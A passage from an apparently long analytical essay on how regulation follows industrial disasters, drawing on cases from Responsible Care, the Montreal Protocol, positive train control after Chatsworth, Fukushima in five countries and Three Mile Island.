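King and Lenox thought some firms had joined to appear responsible and then done little. They contrasted the programme with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which was backed by a government regulator, and suggested that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties.

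Later studies found worse results for pollution than earlier ones had, but better results for safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, using methods meant to separate the programme's effect from differences between firms that join and firms that don't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 69.3 percent, or about three a year for every 100 plants. An alternative method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave less than a quarter of that reduction, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

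Both findings could be right. An explosion at one plant makes people afraid of every chemical plant, while steady emissions mostly embarrass the plant's owner. An association set up to protect a shared reputation would have more reason to press its members to prevent explosions than to cut emissions.

Share prices give this explanation some support. Barnett and King studied 735 firms and 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one firm took about 0.3 percent off the share prices of other firms with plants in the same line of business. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and afterwards it was negligible. Investors may have thought that the plants had become safer, or only that the public and the government had become less likely to punish the whole industry.

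Membership also seems to have helped firms with their regulators. *Does voluntary self-regulation provide regulatory relief?* (2018) found that federal workplace safety officials made fewer planned inspections of members and may have been more lenient during them, although members' overall chance of being inspected did not fall.

The association did change the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative answered King and Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes. From 2005 members also needed third-party certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. This is evidence against the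 view that outside checks alone can fix self-regulation, though it may not apply to regulators who can impose penalties. If the programme had already reduced accidents, there were also fewer left for certification to prevent.

### Telling capture from reliance on expertise

Influence over a statute should be visible in its successive drafts, as when a bill dies in committee, a costly clause disappears between versions, or the final text follows a trade association's proposal. The House's one-day reversal on negligent oil spillers in 1989 looks like a case of this, though proving it would require knowing who spoke to whom that night. Influence over the rules appears when the statute stays strict but the agency misses deadlines, raises thresholds or grants exemptions. The right-to-know law looks like a plain defeat for the chemical industry if judged only by the text passed in October 1986,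 without the shorter forms that came later.

A weaker rule can also have a democratic explanation. Hamilton asks whether the EPA should obey the Congress that wrote the law or the one that now controls its budget. The president also appoints the agency's head. If voters elected a government that promised lighter regulation, an agency that delivers it is not necessarily serving the firms.

Frequent meetings between officials and firms, or a rule that copies an industry standard, are weak evidence of capture because the industry may know the most about the subject. Whether officials could check the advice, and did, is better evidence. Relying on a firm's expertise is easier to justify if officials saw the underlying data, consulted someone with no stake in the answer, and sometimes overruled the firm. Capture is the more likely explanation if they accepted conclusions without data or kept deferring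 after the firm's advice had proved wrong. Private documents that contradict a firm's public statements, like those from the tobacco and oil companies, show that the firm misled people but not that officials were captured, since an honest official can be deceived.

Researchers could check the chemical industry's claims about pollution because a law required firms to publish their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

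## The view that the response follows the technology that is ready

How hard an industry fights a rule depends partly on what compliance would cost, which depends on the available technology. Some people therefore think that technology decides the response. On this view, governments require fixes that already work and leave alone hazards that nobody knows how to fix.

Technology could also turn a firm from an opponent of regulation into a supporter, since a firm that can sell the remedy may gain from the rule. The Option Space, a newsletter on the international politics of AI, reviews past "warning shots", meaning events short of catastrophe that make a larger danger credible. It lists "available solutions" among the conditions for an international agreement, and argues that DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-destroying chemicals, came to support regulation because it had developed profitable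 alternatives.

Technology can enter a response in at least three ways:

- A fix fitted to the failed system lets people go on using it, as double hulls did for oil tankers.
- A substitute does the same job as the dangerous product, which makes a ban affordable.
- A tool that limits the damage moves attention from prevention to defence. Equipment for capping a blown-out oil well does this, as does AI that finds software flaws before attackers can use them.

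The politics depend on whether the available technology is a fix, a substitute or a defensive tool. The owners of the failed system usually have to pay for a fix, while a substitute creates sellers who want the failed system banned. A defensive tool lets the activity continue much as before, so incumbents have good reason to prefer it.

### Ozone and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which breaks down the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

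DuPont owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Its customers acted sooner. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would give up CFC sprays, and other companies followed. By 1978 the United States had banned CFCs in aerosols. This early ban fits the technology view well, because pump-action sprays were a cheap replacement.

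Refrigeration was harder. In 1980 the EPA proposed to regulate the remaining uses, and CFC producers and users formed an association to oppose it. New scientific reports then lowered the predicted ozone loss, the Reagan administration took office, and the EPA did not adopt the proposal. DuPont's chemists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too costly. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and around 1981 they stopped researching substitutes.

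In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Ozone depletion is gradual, but the discovery of a "hole" drew attention much as a sudden disaster does. Scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs had caused the hole. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. That September DuPont announced its support for international limits.

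Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later, in September 1987. It required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. The Protocol has since halted 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

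### Whether substitutes changed DuPont's position

DuPont had no finished replacement for its main refrigerants when it changed its position in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change more to the regulation DuPont expected than to its technology. The environmental manager of its CFC division and the head of the industry association both believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had reason to fear rules that applied only in the United States, whereas a treaty would also bind its foreign rivals. Because of the aerosol ban, American producers had lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market, while European firms went on selling CFCs for sprays.

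Profit mattered too. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with poor margins. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the skill to make them. But this profit depended on regulation. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman in 1988, later wrote that substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price while CFCs remained on sale. The Option Space therefore has the order partly wrong, because DuPont had promising substitutes but it was the prospect of regulation that made them worth developing.

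DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science. The company's own scientists did conclude in 1986 that growing CFC production would deplete ozone. Yet even when DuPont backed the Protocol, it said publicly that the evidence justified a limit but not an immediate reduction. Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who also denied that expiring patents had influenced them, so their account can't settle DuPont's motive, though it is better evidence of the sequence of events.

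The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested directly whether substitutes were ready by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 candidate molecules (*Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, 2023). If a firm had been hiding a breakthrough, patents should have jumped immediately after the signing, because a firm that waited risked losing the invention to a competitor. Instead, patents were few and flat until 1987 and then climbed gradually, with a statistically significant rise from 1989.

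Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals that have no connection to ozone:

effect = change in patents on substitutes after 1987 − change in patents on the comparison chemicals

By this method, the Protocol increased patents by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. An alternative method, which weights the comparison chemicals to resemble the substitutes more closely, gave about 135 and 180 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates are large. Patents rose about as much for molecules not used in consumer appliances, which is evidence against consumer pressure as the explanation.

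Dates alone cannot separate the treaty's effect from the effects of events around it. The panel's findings and DuPont's decision to stop production came only six months after the signing, and both would have encouraged chemists to work on substitutes. Whichever explanation is right, most of the work came after firms had reason to think that CFCs would be phased out.

By the time of the negotiations, however, chemists had known many of the candidate substitutes for decades, and one was already in large-scale production. Industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within five years, and recycling and more careful use could achieve much of the first cut. The remaining work was to test toxicity, make the chemicals cheaply in bulk and redesign equipment. This supports a weaker version of the technology view, in which governments need a credible forecast that a remedy is within reach.

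DuPont's own profit forecast was too optimistic. Electronics firms, its most profitable remaining customers, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. Congress taxed some of the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited several of the substitutes. But expecting a profit had been enough to change the company's position.

### Chatsworth and positive train control

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch left in the wrong position. Equipment along the track sends instructions by radio to a computer on the locomotive, which applies the brakes if the driver does not.

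The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. In 1970, after a collision in Connecticut, it first asked the railroad regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, to study automatic train control. It put the idea on its first list of "most wanted" safety improvements in 1990, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018). The regulator declined to require train control because of the cost. In the late 1990s, an advisory committee estimated that the largest railroads would spend $1.2 billion to $7.8 billion over 20 years to avoid accidents costing $500 million to $850 million, according to Peterman's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (2008).

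In 2005 a train collision in Graniteville, South Carolina, released chlorine gas that killed nine people, which helped bring the issue of train control to Congress. In October 2007 the House voted 377 to 38 for a bill that gave the largest railroads until the end of 2014 to install it. The Senate passed its own version on August 1, 2008, which gave them until the end of 2018. The Bush administration objected that the technology was unproven and the House's deadline arbitrary.

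Six weeks after the Senate vote, on September 12, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people, and emergency crews took 102 injured passengers to hospital. The NTSB's *Collision of Metrolink Train 111 with Union Pacific Train LOF65-12* blamed the commuter train's driver, who had been texting, and named the lack of positive train control as a contributing cause.

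President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on October 16, 34 days after the collision. It required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains and on busy freight lines that carried poisonous gases. The Chatsworth collision sped up a measure that both chambers had already approved in some form. The collision may also explain why the final law covered commuter railroads, which the House mandate had not, and why its deadline was much closer to the House's than to the Senate's.

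The technology was less ready than the deadline implied. Railroads had built working prototypes since the 1980s but judged them too expensive to install nationwide. In 2013 GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that railroads were still developing more than 20 major components. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that most railroads expected to miss the deadline.

Freight railroads warned that they would stop carrying certain toxic chemicals well before the deadline, according to the House Transportation Committee (2018). These included chlorine, which purifies drinking water, and ammonia, which farmers use as fertiliser. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment by then. Five months earlier, a speeding Amtrak train had derailed in Philadelphia, killing eight people. The NTSB said positive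 train control would have prevented the accident.

On December 29, 2020, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required route miles, two days before the final deadline. The project involved 41 railroads and about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans.

The regulator eventually estimated that full implementation would cost about $14 billion. It valued the safety benefits at $90 million a year, or $1.8 billion over 20 years. According to GAO, the regulator had estimated that the 2010 rule would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years, with future spending discounted at 3 percent a year.

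Resor, Smith and Patel were more hopeful in *Positive Train Control*. They expected the technology to cost $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion on the largest railroads and to bring benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. Benefits that large would require a system that also helped railroads run more trains and save fuel. Most railroads installed a simpler system that met the law but brought them little or no business benefit. Unlike DuPont, they had nothing to sell, and they continued to seek delays.

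### When the rule comes before the device

In both examples, part of the technology came after the rule. "Technology forcing" is regulation that sets a requirement no existing product can meet, so that firms must develop one. This reverses the causal claim, because the new product is then a result of the policy.

A government can force the development of a technology without knowing what it will look like. The Montreal Protocol limited the quantity of CFCs and left firms to find replacements. American law specified what train control had to prevent and left the design to the railroads. Dugoua describes a series of ozone agreements in which each binding cut led firms to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of the next cut and made stricter targets possible. If she is right, there is no single answer to whether technology or policy came first, because each helped the other advance.

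Technology forcing also requires a believable threat. A CFC maker that failed to develop a substitute could expect to lose customers to one that succeeded. Shutting down railroads that missed the 2015 deadline would also have hurt cities and farmers, so the railroads could reasonably expect Congress to relent.

### A visible device and a useful one

Another objection is that officials may require a device because it addresses the accident in the news, even if other measures would save more lives. The Congressional Research Service reports that positive train control should prevent less than 2 percent of the roughly 2,000 train collisions and derailments each year. Of the 7,695 people who died in rail accidents in the ten years to February 2016, 58 percent were trespassers, 37 percent were at road crossings, and 75 people were passengers. Sensors that stop a train when a vehicle is on a crossing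 might save more lives and could use the same equipment, but the law did not require them.

Supporters of the mandate can reasonably reply that most of the other collisions and derailments happen in rail yards and are less severe, and that an average is a poor measure of the risk from a rare release of chlorine in a city. Congress also had the cost estimates, and in the Federal Register (2010) the regulator described the law as a decision that safety justified the system despite its cost. These points support the mandate as a judgement about which risks matter most, but they do not make train control the cheapest way to prevent deaths. The benefits also depend on operators keeping the equipment on. In Spain in 2013, 79 people died when a train took a curve too fast with its control system switched off.

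The history of automatic train stops fits the technology view less well. These devices, which apply the brakes when a driver fails to respond to a signal, date from the early twentieth century. Since 1947 federal rules have required them or similar devices for passenger trains travelling faster than 79 miles an hour. The regulator reviewed that threshold in 1984 and left it unchanged, and the line at Chatsworth had no such device. Equipment that could have reduced the risk had been available for decades without a rule requiring it for slower trains.

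Train control does not clearly show whether ready technology or a prepared proposal decides the response, because prototypes and bills both existed before Chatsworth, and the NTSB had promoted the idea for years. Congress could have ordered automatic train stops, an older device that was ready to use, on commuter lines straight away. It instead required positive train control, the system in the pending bills, although railroads had not finished developing it. That favours the prepared proposal, but only weakly, because positive train control also prevents accidents that the older equipment would miss. A better test would be a disaster after which officials had a working device but no draft that required it.

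## The view that the accepted account of the cause decides the response

Officials judge whether a device or a draft law is a suitable remedy by what they think went wrong. If Congress had blamed the Chatsworth collision only on a texting driver, a ban on phones in the cab might have seemed enough. People who stress framing think that the argument over the cause comes first, and that whoever wins it narrows the choice of remedies.

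### Causal stories

The usual vocabulary for this view comes from the political scientist Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989). She argued that people see a hardship as fate rather than a political problem until they believe that human action caused it or could prevent it.

Stone sorted causal stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. In an accidental story nobody did either, so the cause is nature or bad luck. In an intentional story someone knowingly caused harm. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of cigarette makers who kept selling tobacco after they had evidence of its dangers. In an inadvertent story people acted on purpose but did not intend the harm, which covers carelessness and the unforeseen side effects of a well-meant policy.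 In a mechanical story a machine or an official carried out somebody else's instructions exactly.

Suppose a coach runs off a mountain road and fourteen passengers die. Investigators find that a cloudburst had just flooded the road, that the brake pads were worn, that the driver had started work three weeks earlier, and that an automatic controller had kept the coach at its scheduled speed on the way down.

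| Type of story | What people say happened | Who is responsible | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | No driver could have stopped on that road in that storm | Nobody | Aid for the families, faster rescue |
| Intentional | The owner knew about the brakes and sent the coach out anyway | The owner | Prosecution |
| Inadvertent (carelessness) | A mechanic forgot to check the brakes | The garage | Inspections, training, liability |
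| Inadvertent (side effect) | A new limit on drivers' hours made the company hire beginners | The ministry that wrote the limit | A change to the rule |
| Mechanical | The controller did what its makers had programmed it to do | The manufacturer | A recall, and official approval of controllers |

Each story starts from a fact, so studying the wreck further would not settle which story to act on. The stories of intent and of carelessness both start from the worn brake pads and differ only over what the owner knew, which is why lawyers ask for maintenance records and emails.

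Stone expected people who want reform to argue that a harm was not an accident, and preferably that it was intentional. She expected those they accuse to call it an accident or, if that fails, inadvertent. The chairman of Massey Energy used the accident defence when he called the Upper Big Branch explosion a natural disaster. Blaming a machine can also protect staff. In 2018 an employee's mistake led the state of Hawaii to send out a false warning of a missile attack, but officials attributed the slow correction to a flaw in the alert system.

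Besides affecting reputations, an accepted story about the cause affects who people think should stop, change or pay. It also gives authority to whoever claims to know the fix, and it can unite people who had not thought of themselves as victims of the same thing. Stone illustrated these claims with examples rather than testing them on a sample of cases, so her article is a better guide to what people argue about than to how much their arguments affect the response.

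### The contest between office-holders and critics

Governments are parties to this argument because they usually licensed or inspected the system that failed. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The tactics he lists include keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else, and switching sides when their position is unpopular.

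Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell turned the idea into a theory of crises in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), describing a contest over three matters.

The first dispute is about severity. One side may call the event an unfortunate incident that needs no special response. Others may see it as a grave threat and want to defend the country's existing arrangements against it. Critics may say that it exposes a fault in those arrangements and is a chance to replace them. The second dispute is about blame. The opposition must decide whether to attack the office-holders, who must decide whether to accept or deny responsibility. The third is about policy, between advocates of change and defenders of the status quo. The disputes over blame and policy can end differently, since a minister may resign while the policy survives, or keep the job by giving up the policy.

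In a comparison of 15 cases, including floods, terrorist attacks, scandals and technological failures, no side regularly gained. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's handling of the Elbe floods in August 2002 helped him win re-election in Germany a month later. In Spain, José María Aznar's government blamed Basque separatists for the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Evidence soon pointed to Islamists, and his party lost the election three days after the attack.

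The cases suggested that office-holders do better when the cause is plausibly outside their control and when they have not been in power long, since a new government can blame the last one. An election soon after the disaster gives both sides more to gain or lose. Office-holders tended to face milder consequences when the main investigator was an expert commission rather than parliament, perhaps because experts spend more time on technical causes and less on ministers.

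These are hypotheses, not measured effects. The three authors chose crises that had produced a framing contest, so the cases cannot show how often a disaster leads to no such contest. With 15 cases and at least as many differences between them, nobody can separate the effect of an inquiry from that of an election. Boin and 't Hart later warned in *From Crisis to Reform?* (2022) that research gives advocates of reform through crisis little cause for optimism. They still thought that the prospects of reform depend partly on which frame becomes dominant.

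### Fukushima in five countries

When several countries respond differently to the same accident, the event cannot explain the differences. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 45 minutes later, tsunami waves of up to 15 metres flooded the backup generators, which stood in basements. Without cooling, three reactors melted down. The plant's design allowed for a wave of 5.7 metres, although people had been warning of larger ones for more than a decade. These facts could support an account that blamed an extraordinary wave or one that blamed a negligent operator.

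In *The Shelf Life of a Socio-Technical Disaster*, Hoffman and Durlak (2016) coded the causes given for the accident in official reports and testimony from the United States, France and Germany. American officials mostly described a natural event that had overwhelmed one plant. A task force of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States and made 12 recommendations. The main changes that followed concerned extreme external events, vents to prevent hydrogen build-up, and gauges in spent-fuel pools. Hoffman and Durlak found no sign that officials had considered reducing nuclear output.

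They call such reports "fantasy documents", a sociologist's term for plans that justify continuing a dangerous activity instead of preparing for its risks. That seems too harsh, because the American rule on gauges addressed a real failure. Workers at Fukushima had no reliable gauges, wrongly feared that the fuel pools were running dry, and diverted scarce resources to them. But the criticism has some basis, since the task force knew that many American plants relied on old data about hazards and could have used this to argue that the two countries' plants were alike.

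French officials also blamed extreme natural forces, and told operators to build a "hardened safety core", a set of last-resort systems that should survive worse events than the plant's original design assumed. In 2015 France did pass a law to cut the nuclear share of its electricity from 75 to 50 percent by 2025, but its backers presented it as a way to diversify supply, and it honoured President François Hollande's 2012 campaign promise. From 2017 the government came to see the target as a threat to energy security, according to the trade publication Power Technology.

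Britain changed its policy least. Its chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, reported in 2011 that he saw no reason to curtail the operation of British nuclear plants. That June, three months after the accident, the government confirmed eight sites as suitable for new plants.

Germany gave up nuclear power altogether. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law to close all the country's reactors by about 2022. Angela Merkel, who became chancellor in 2005, thought it "absurd" to close safe plants that emit no carbon dioxide, according to the broadcaster DW. In 2010 her government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, which revived the anti-nuclear movement. On March 12, 2011, the day after the earthquake, about 60,000 people formed a 27-mile human chain in Baden-Württemberg, which the organisers had planned before the accident. Merkel's party faced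 a state election there two weeks later.

Merkel's first reaction resembled the American one. "We know how safe our plants are," she told reporters, adding that Germany did not face such earthquakes or waves. On March 14 and 15 she suspended the extension and ordered the seven oldest reactors shut down. She now said that what experts had considered impossible had happened in a highly developed country with high safety standards. Her party still lost Baden-Württemberg to a Green-led coalition.

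Two official bodies then gave her different advice. The Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of technical experts, found German plants much safer than Japanese ones and recommended no major change of policy. The Ethics Commission, led by a former environment minister, considered whether any country should accept the risk. Its members wrote that the risks of nuclear power had not changed since Fukushima, but that more people now understood that a major accident could happen. They recommended a complete exit. On June 30 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Looking back*, the Left Party objected only because it wanted a faster exit.

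After the Fukushima accident, Japan took every reactor offline, and the nuclear share of its electricity fell from 29.3 percent in 2010 to 1.7 percent in 2013. In September 2012 the government planned to give up nuclear power by the end of the 2030s, but a new government elected that December dropped the plan. Operators began restarting reactors in August 2015, and Big Think reported that Prime Minister Fumio Kishida later set out to restart more. A commission appointed by parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the operator, the government and the old regulator. The lasting reform was a new regulator, independent of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

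### Laws, parties and industries already in place

Japan kept nuclear power even though its official account was the most damning of the five, so the account alone cannot explain why the responses differed. Conditions from before 2011 explain much of the difference.

Jewell (2017) compared Germany and Japan in the years before the German law of 2002. German nuclear firms had received no domestic orders for 15 years, and large companies such as Siemens had begun to move into other businesses. Coal was a strong rival to nuclear power in Germany, which had around 70,000 coal-mining jobs, compared with about 1,000 in Japan. Japan's nuclear industry was growing, wind power had never become widespread there, and politicians who worried about energy supply saw no plausible alternative to nuclear power.

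Germany's 2002 law made the 2011 exit much easier. So did a 2000 act that guaranteed prices for renewable electricity, whose share of generation rose from 7 percent in 2000 to 23 percent in 2012, according to The Conversation. The 2011 decision dramatically reversed Merkel's 2010 policy, but it roughly restored the original closing date under the 2002 law.

Party competition differed too. In Germany the Greens had already governed nationally and could take votes from Merkel's party in a state her party had long held. American and French protesters had no comparable party close to winning an important election that month. France also got most of its electricity from reactors run by a largely state-owned company, so giving up nuclear power would have meant replacing most of its supply. In Britain the governments before and after the 2010 election had both supported new nuclear plants, partly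 to meet climate targets.

Hoffman and Durlak add that long-standing ties between Germany and Japan, from nineteenth-century legal advisers to post-war reconstruction, helped German activists make the accident feel close. This is the least convincing part of their explanation. The United States occupied Japan after the war and remained its closest ally, yet Americans did not draw the same lesson. The activists' most effective argument was that Japan was technologically advanced, and activists in any rich country could have made the same argument.

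### Why one account prevails

Giving the first account is a weak advantage. Merkel's assurance that German plants were safe lasted about three days, and Aznar's version of the Madrid bombings did not last until polling day. In the United States the first account did last, but the regulator and the industry both kept supporting it.

Physical evidence is more useful for ruling out accounts of a disaster's cause than for choosing among those that remain. Nobody could deny that a wave had flooded the generators at Fukushima, but German voters could not tell from that whether Japan had built one plant badly or engineers everywhere underestimate rare events.

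The backing of an authoritative inquiry does not seem to be decisive. Merkel had two inquiries and followed the one that recommended closure, and she had shut down the oldest reactors before either reported. A government partly chooses the account when it chooses the panel, and the questions it sets may matter more than the members' prestige. Engineers told to assess safety will usually propose safety improvements, while a panel told to decide whether a risk is acceptable can propose giving up the technology.

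An account with a clear culprit is easier for the public to follow, but it can lead to a narrower remedy. Japanese investigators could blame an operator and a regulator, so a better regulator was a fitting response. The German case for leaving nuclear power was based on the view that the technology itself was uncontrollable, not on any German wrongdoing, so a new regulator would not have resolved the concern.

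All five governments adopted accounts of the cause that came with a feasible remedy. Germany's was to close its nuclear plants and replace them with renewables, while France and the United States chose to protect existing plants better. This suggests that officials are unlikely to accept an account they cannot act on. It does not explain why German officials preferred closure, since they could also have chosen better protection.

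Stone thought that a causal story is more likely to succeed if its remedy requires no radical shift of wealth or power. Britain, France and the United States fit this expectation. Germany fits it less well, because the utilities that owned the reactors stood to lose billions and later sued. Their opposition was less formidable because renewable energy firms stood to gain and Siemens had other business, but the utilities still had considerable power.

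Stone also expected stories that match widely held beliefs to succeed, and this is the expectation that the comparison best supports. Germans had distrusted nuclear power since at least the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Hoffman and Durlak cite a count of newspaper articles from late February to early April 2011, which found 211 German articles on the accident's relevance to German plants and 50 French articles on its relevance to French plants. Editors may have been responding to the coming elections, though, so the count does not show that coverage changed policy. Existing beliefs also do not explain the timing, since they were much the same in 2010, when Merkel extended the reactors' lives. New doubts do not always lead to action either. A poll after the accident found that 43 percent of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, down from 57 percent in 2008, but American policy on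 nuclear output did not change.

### Whether the account has an effect of its own

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that framing did not affect the decision. On this reading, Merkel acted because she feared losing an election, had an old law to return to and could count on a growing renewables industry. The Ethics Commission would then have only supplied a public reason for a decision she had already made. The case also fits Weaver's theory well, as an example of a politician abandoning an unpopular position. Hoffman and Durlak themselves call the commission's report political cover, and concede that its message would not have been enough without the other conditions.

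The dates support the sceptic's view of the commission but are less decisive about framing in general. The 2002 law, the renewables industry and the election calendar all existed in February 2011, when Merkel's government was still defending longer lives for its reactors. The accident did not damage any German plant or make one more dangerous, so it could change German policy only by changing what people believed about German reactors, or what politicians thought voters believed. Some interpretation of the accident must therefore have been part of the cause. It remains unclear whether activists and commissions shaped that interpretation or whether most Germans would have reached it on their own.

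Five countries that differ in so many ways cannot settle this. The best evidence would be a remedy that changed when the accepted cause changed, with everything else much the same. Other observations would also help:

- Officials pass over a ready proposal because it does not address the accepted cause. Congress came close to this in 1980, when it dropped the oil provisions and passed the hazardous waste law after Love Canal.
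- A firm with plenty of influence loses on the clauses that concern its accepted fault and keeps winning on the others.
- Researchers give randomly chosen groups different accounts of one accident, and the groups then favour different remedies. This would show an effect on opinion, though not on governments.

Japan's new regulator partly meets the first of these tests. Officials removed regulation from the ministry that promoted nuclear power, which makes sense only if the closeness of regulator and promoter was part of the problem. They could have kept the old agency and tightened its technical standards, much as the American regulator did for its own plants. But Parliament passed the law creating the new regulator in June 2012, about two weeks before the parliamentary commission published its report. If an account of the cause shaped that law, politicians had accepted it before the commission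 endorsed it.

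## Three Mile Island

Investigators argued over the cause of the Three Mile Island accident for most of 1979, but regulators and utilities started on several remedies before the argument ended.

### The evacuation and public opinion

On Friday, March 30, two days after the accident began, Governor Dick Thornburgh of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and preschool-age children within five miles of the plant to leave. About 140,000 people left, many times the number his advice covered. On Saturday Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told reporters that an evacuation out to twenty miles might be necessary. His staff feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor could explode. By Sunday afternoon experts agreed that the hydrogen could not burn, because the reactor contained no free oxygen. The historian J. Samuel Walker, in *Three Mile Island*, quotes an industry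 scientist who complained that the NRC had failed at "sophomore-level nuclear engineering".

In New York Times–CBS polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in July 1977 to 46 percent on April 5, 1979, and opposition rose from 21 to 41 percent. Support for a plant in the respondent's own community fell from 55 to 38 percent. These polls were 21 months apart, so the accident may not account for the whole change. In Harris polls taken closer together, in October 1978 and early April 1979, support fell only from 57 to 52 percent. In a Gallup poll, 65 percent opposed shutting down all working reactors. Still, at least 65,000 people rallied in Washington on May 6, in the largest American protest against nuclear power up to that time.

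### The Kemeny Commission

In April President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The White House avoided candidates with strong views for or against nuclear power. The twelve members had six months, and they reported on October 30.

The commission that investigated the accident concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept it minor if people had not failed, and it meant many people besides the operators on duty. In 1977 a similar sequence of events had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. Neither the reactor's manufacturer nor the NRC gave other plants an effective warning. The same year an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted a report explaining how operators could misjudge the amount of coolant in the core by relying on one water gauge, as they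 later did at Three Mile Island. The manufacturer and the NRC both had drafts of his report and did not pursue it. The commission found that the NRC, as then organised, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

Despite this verdict, the commission did not recommend a halt to construction. One motion would have stopped new construction permits until Congress and the president had considered the various inquiries. It needed seven votes and received six, with four members against and two abstaining. At a joint congressional hearing on the report, Representative Edward Markey pointed out that eight members had supported some form of moratorium. He compared the result to repairing a faulty car while it was still moving. The House Interior Committee had already voted 23 to 7 for his own moratorium on construction permits. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in his column *In the Public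 Interest* that the industry was relieved by the report.

Carter replied on December 7. His staff had fully endorsed 38 of the 44 recommendations, but he rejected the most controversial one, to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. He removed Hendrie as chairman and proposed giving future chairmen more power. The NRC had stopped issuing licences and permits while it studied the accident. Carter supported this pause but wanted it to end within six months. Oil prices had risen sharply that summer, and he said the country did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power".

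### Four accounts of the cause

The NRC's own inspectors finished their investigation first, in July 1979, and mostly blamed the operators. They cited the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, for 148 violations, and the NRC fined it $155,000. The fine would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. Better training was the obvious remedy for operator error, so the NRC set stricter licensing requirements for senior operators and had them practise more on simulators.

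Others blamed the control room. Representative James Weaver of Oregon, who led a House inquiry, said the operators were highly competent but that no one could have made sense of 100 alarms in the first minutes. No instrument showed directly whether the relief valve was open or how much water covered the core. An NRC task force recommended instruments for both, and the agency's 1980 action plan included control room improvements.

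Kemeny and a second inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, both supported the account that blamed a complacent regulator. Rogovin described the agency as "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all". The NRC responded by creating an office to collect and analyse reports from working plants, so that it would not overlook another incident like the one at Davis-Besse. It also installed direct telephone lines to every plant and expanded a programme, begun in 1977, that stationed inspectors at plants full time.

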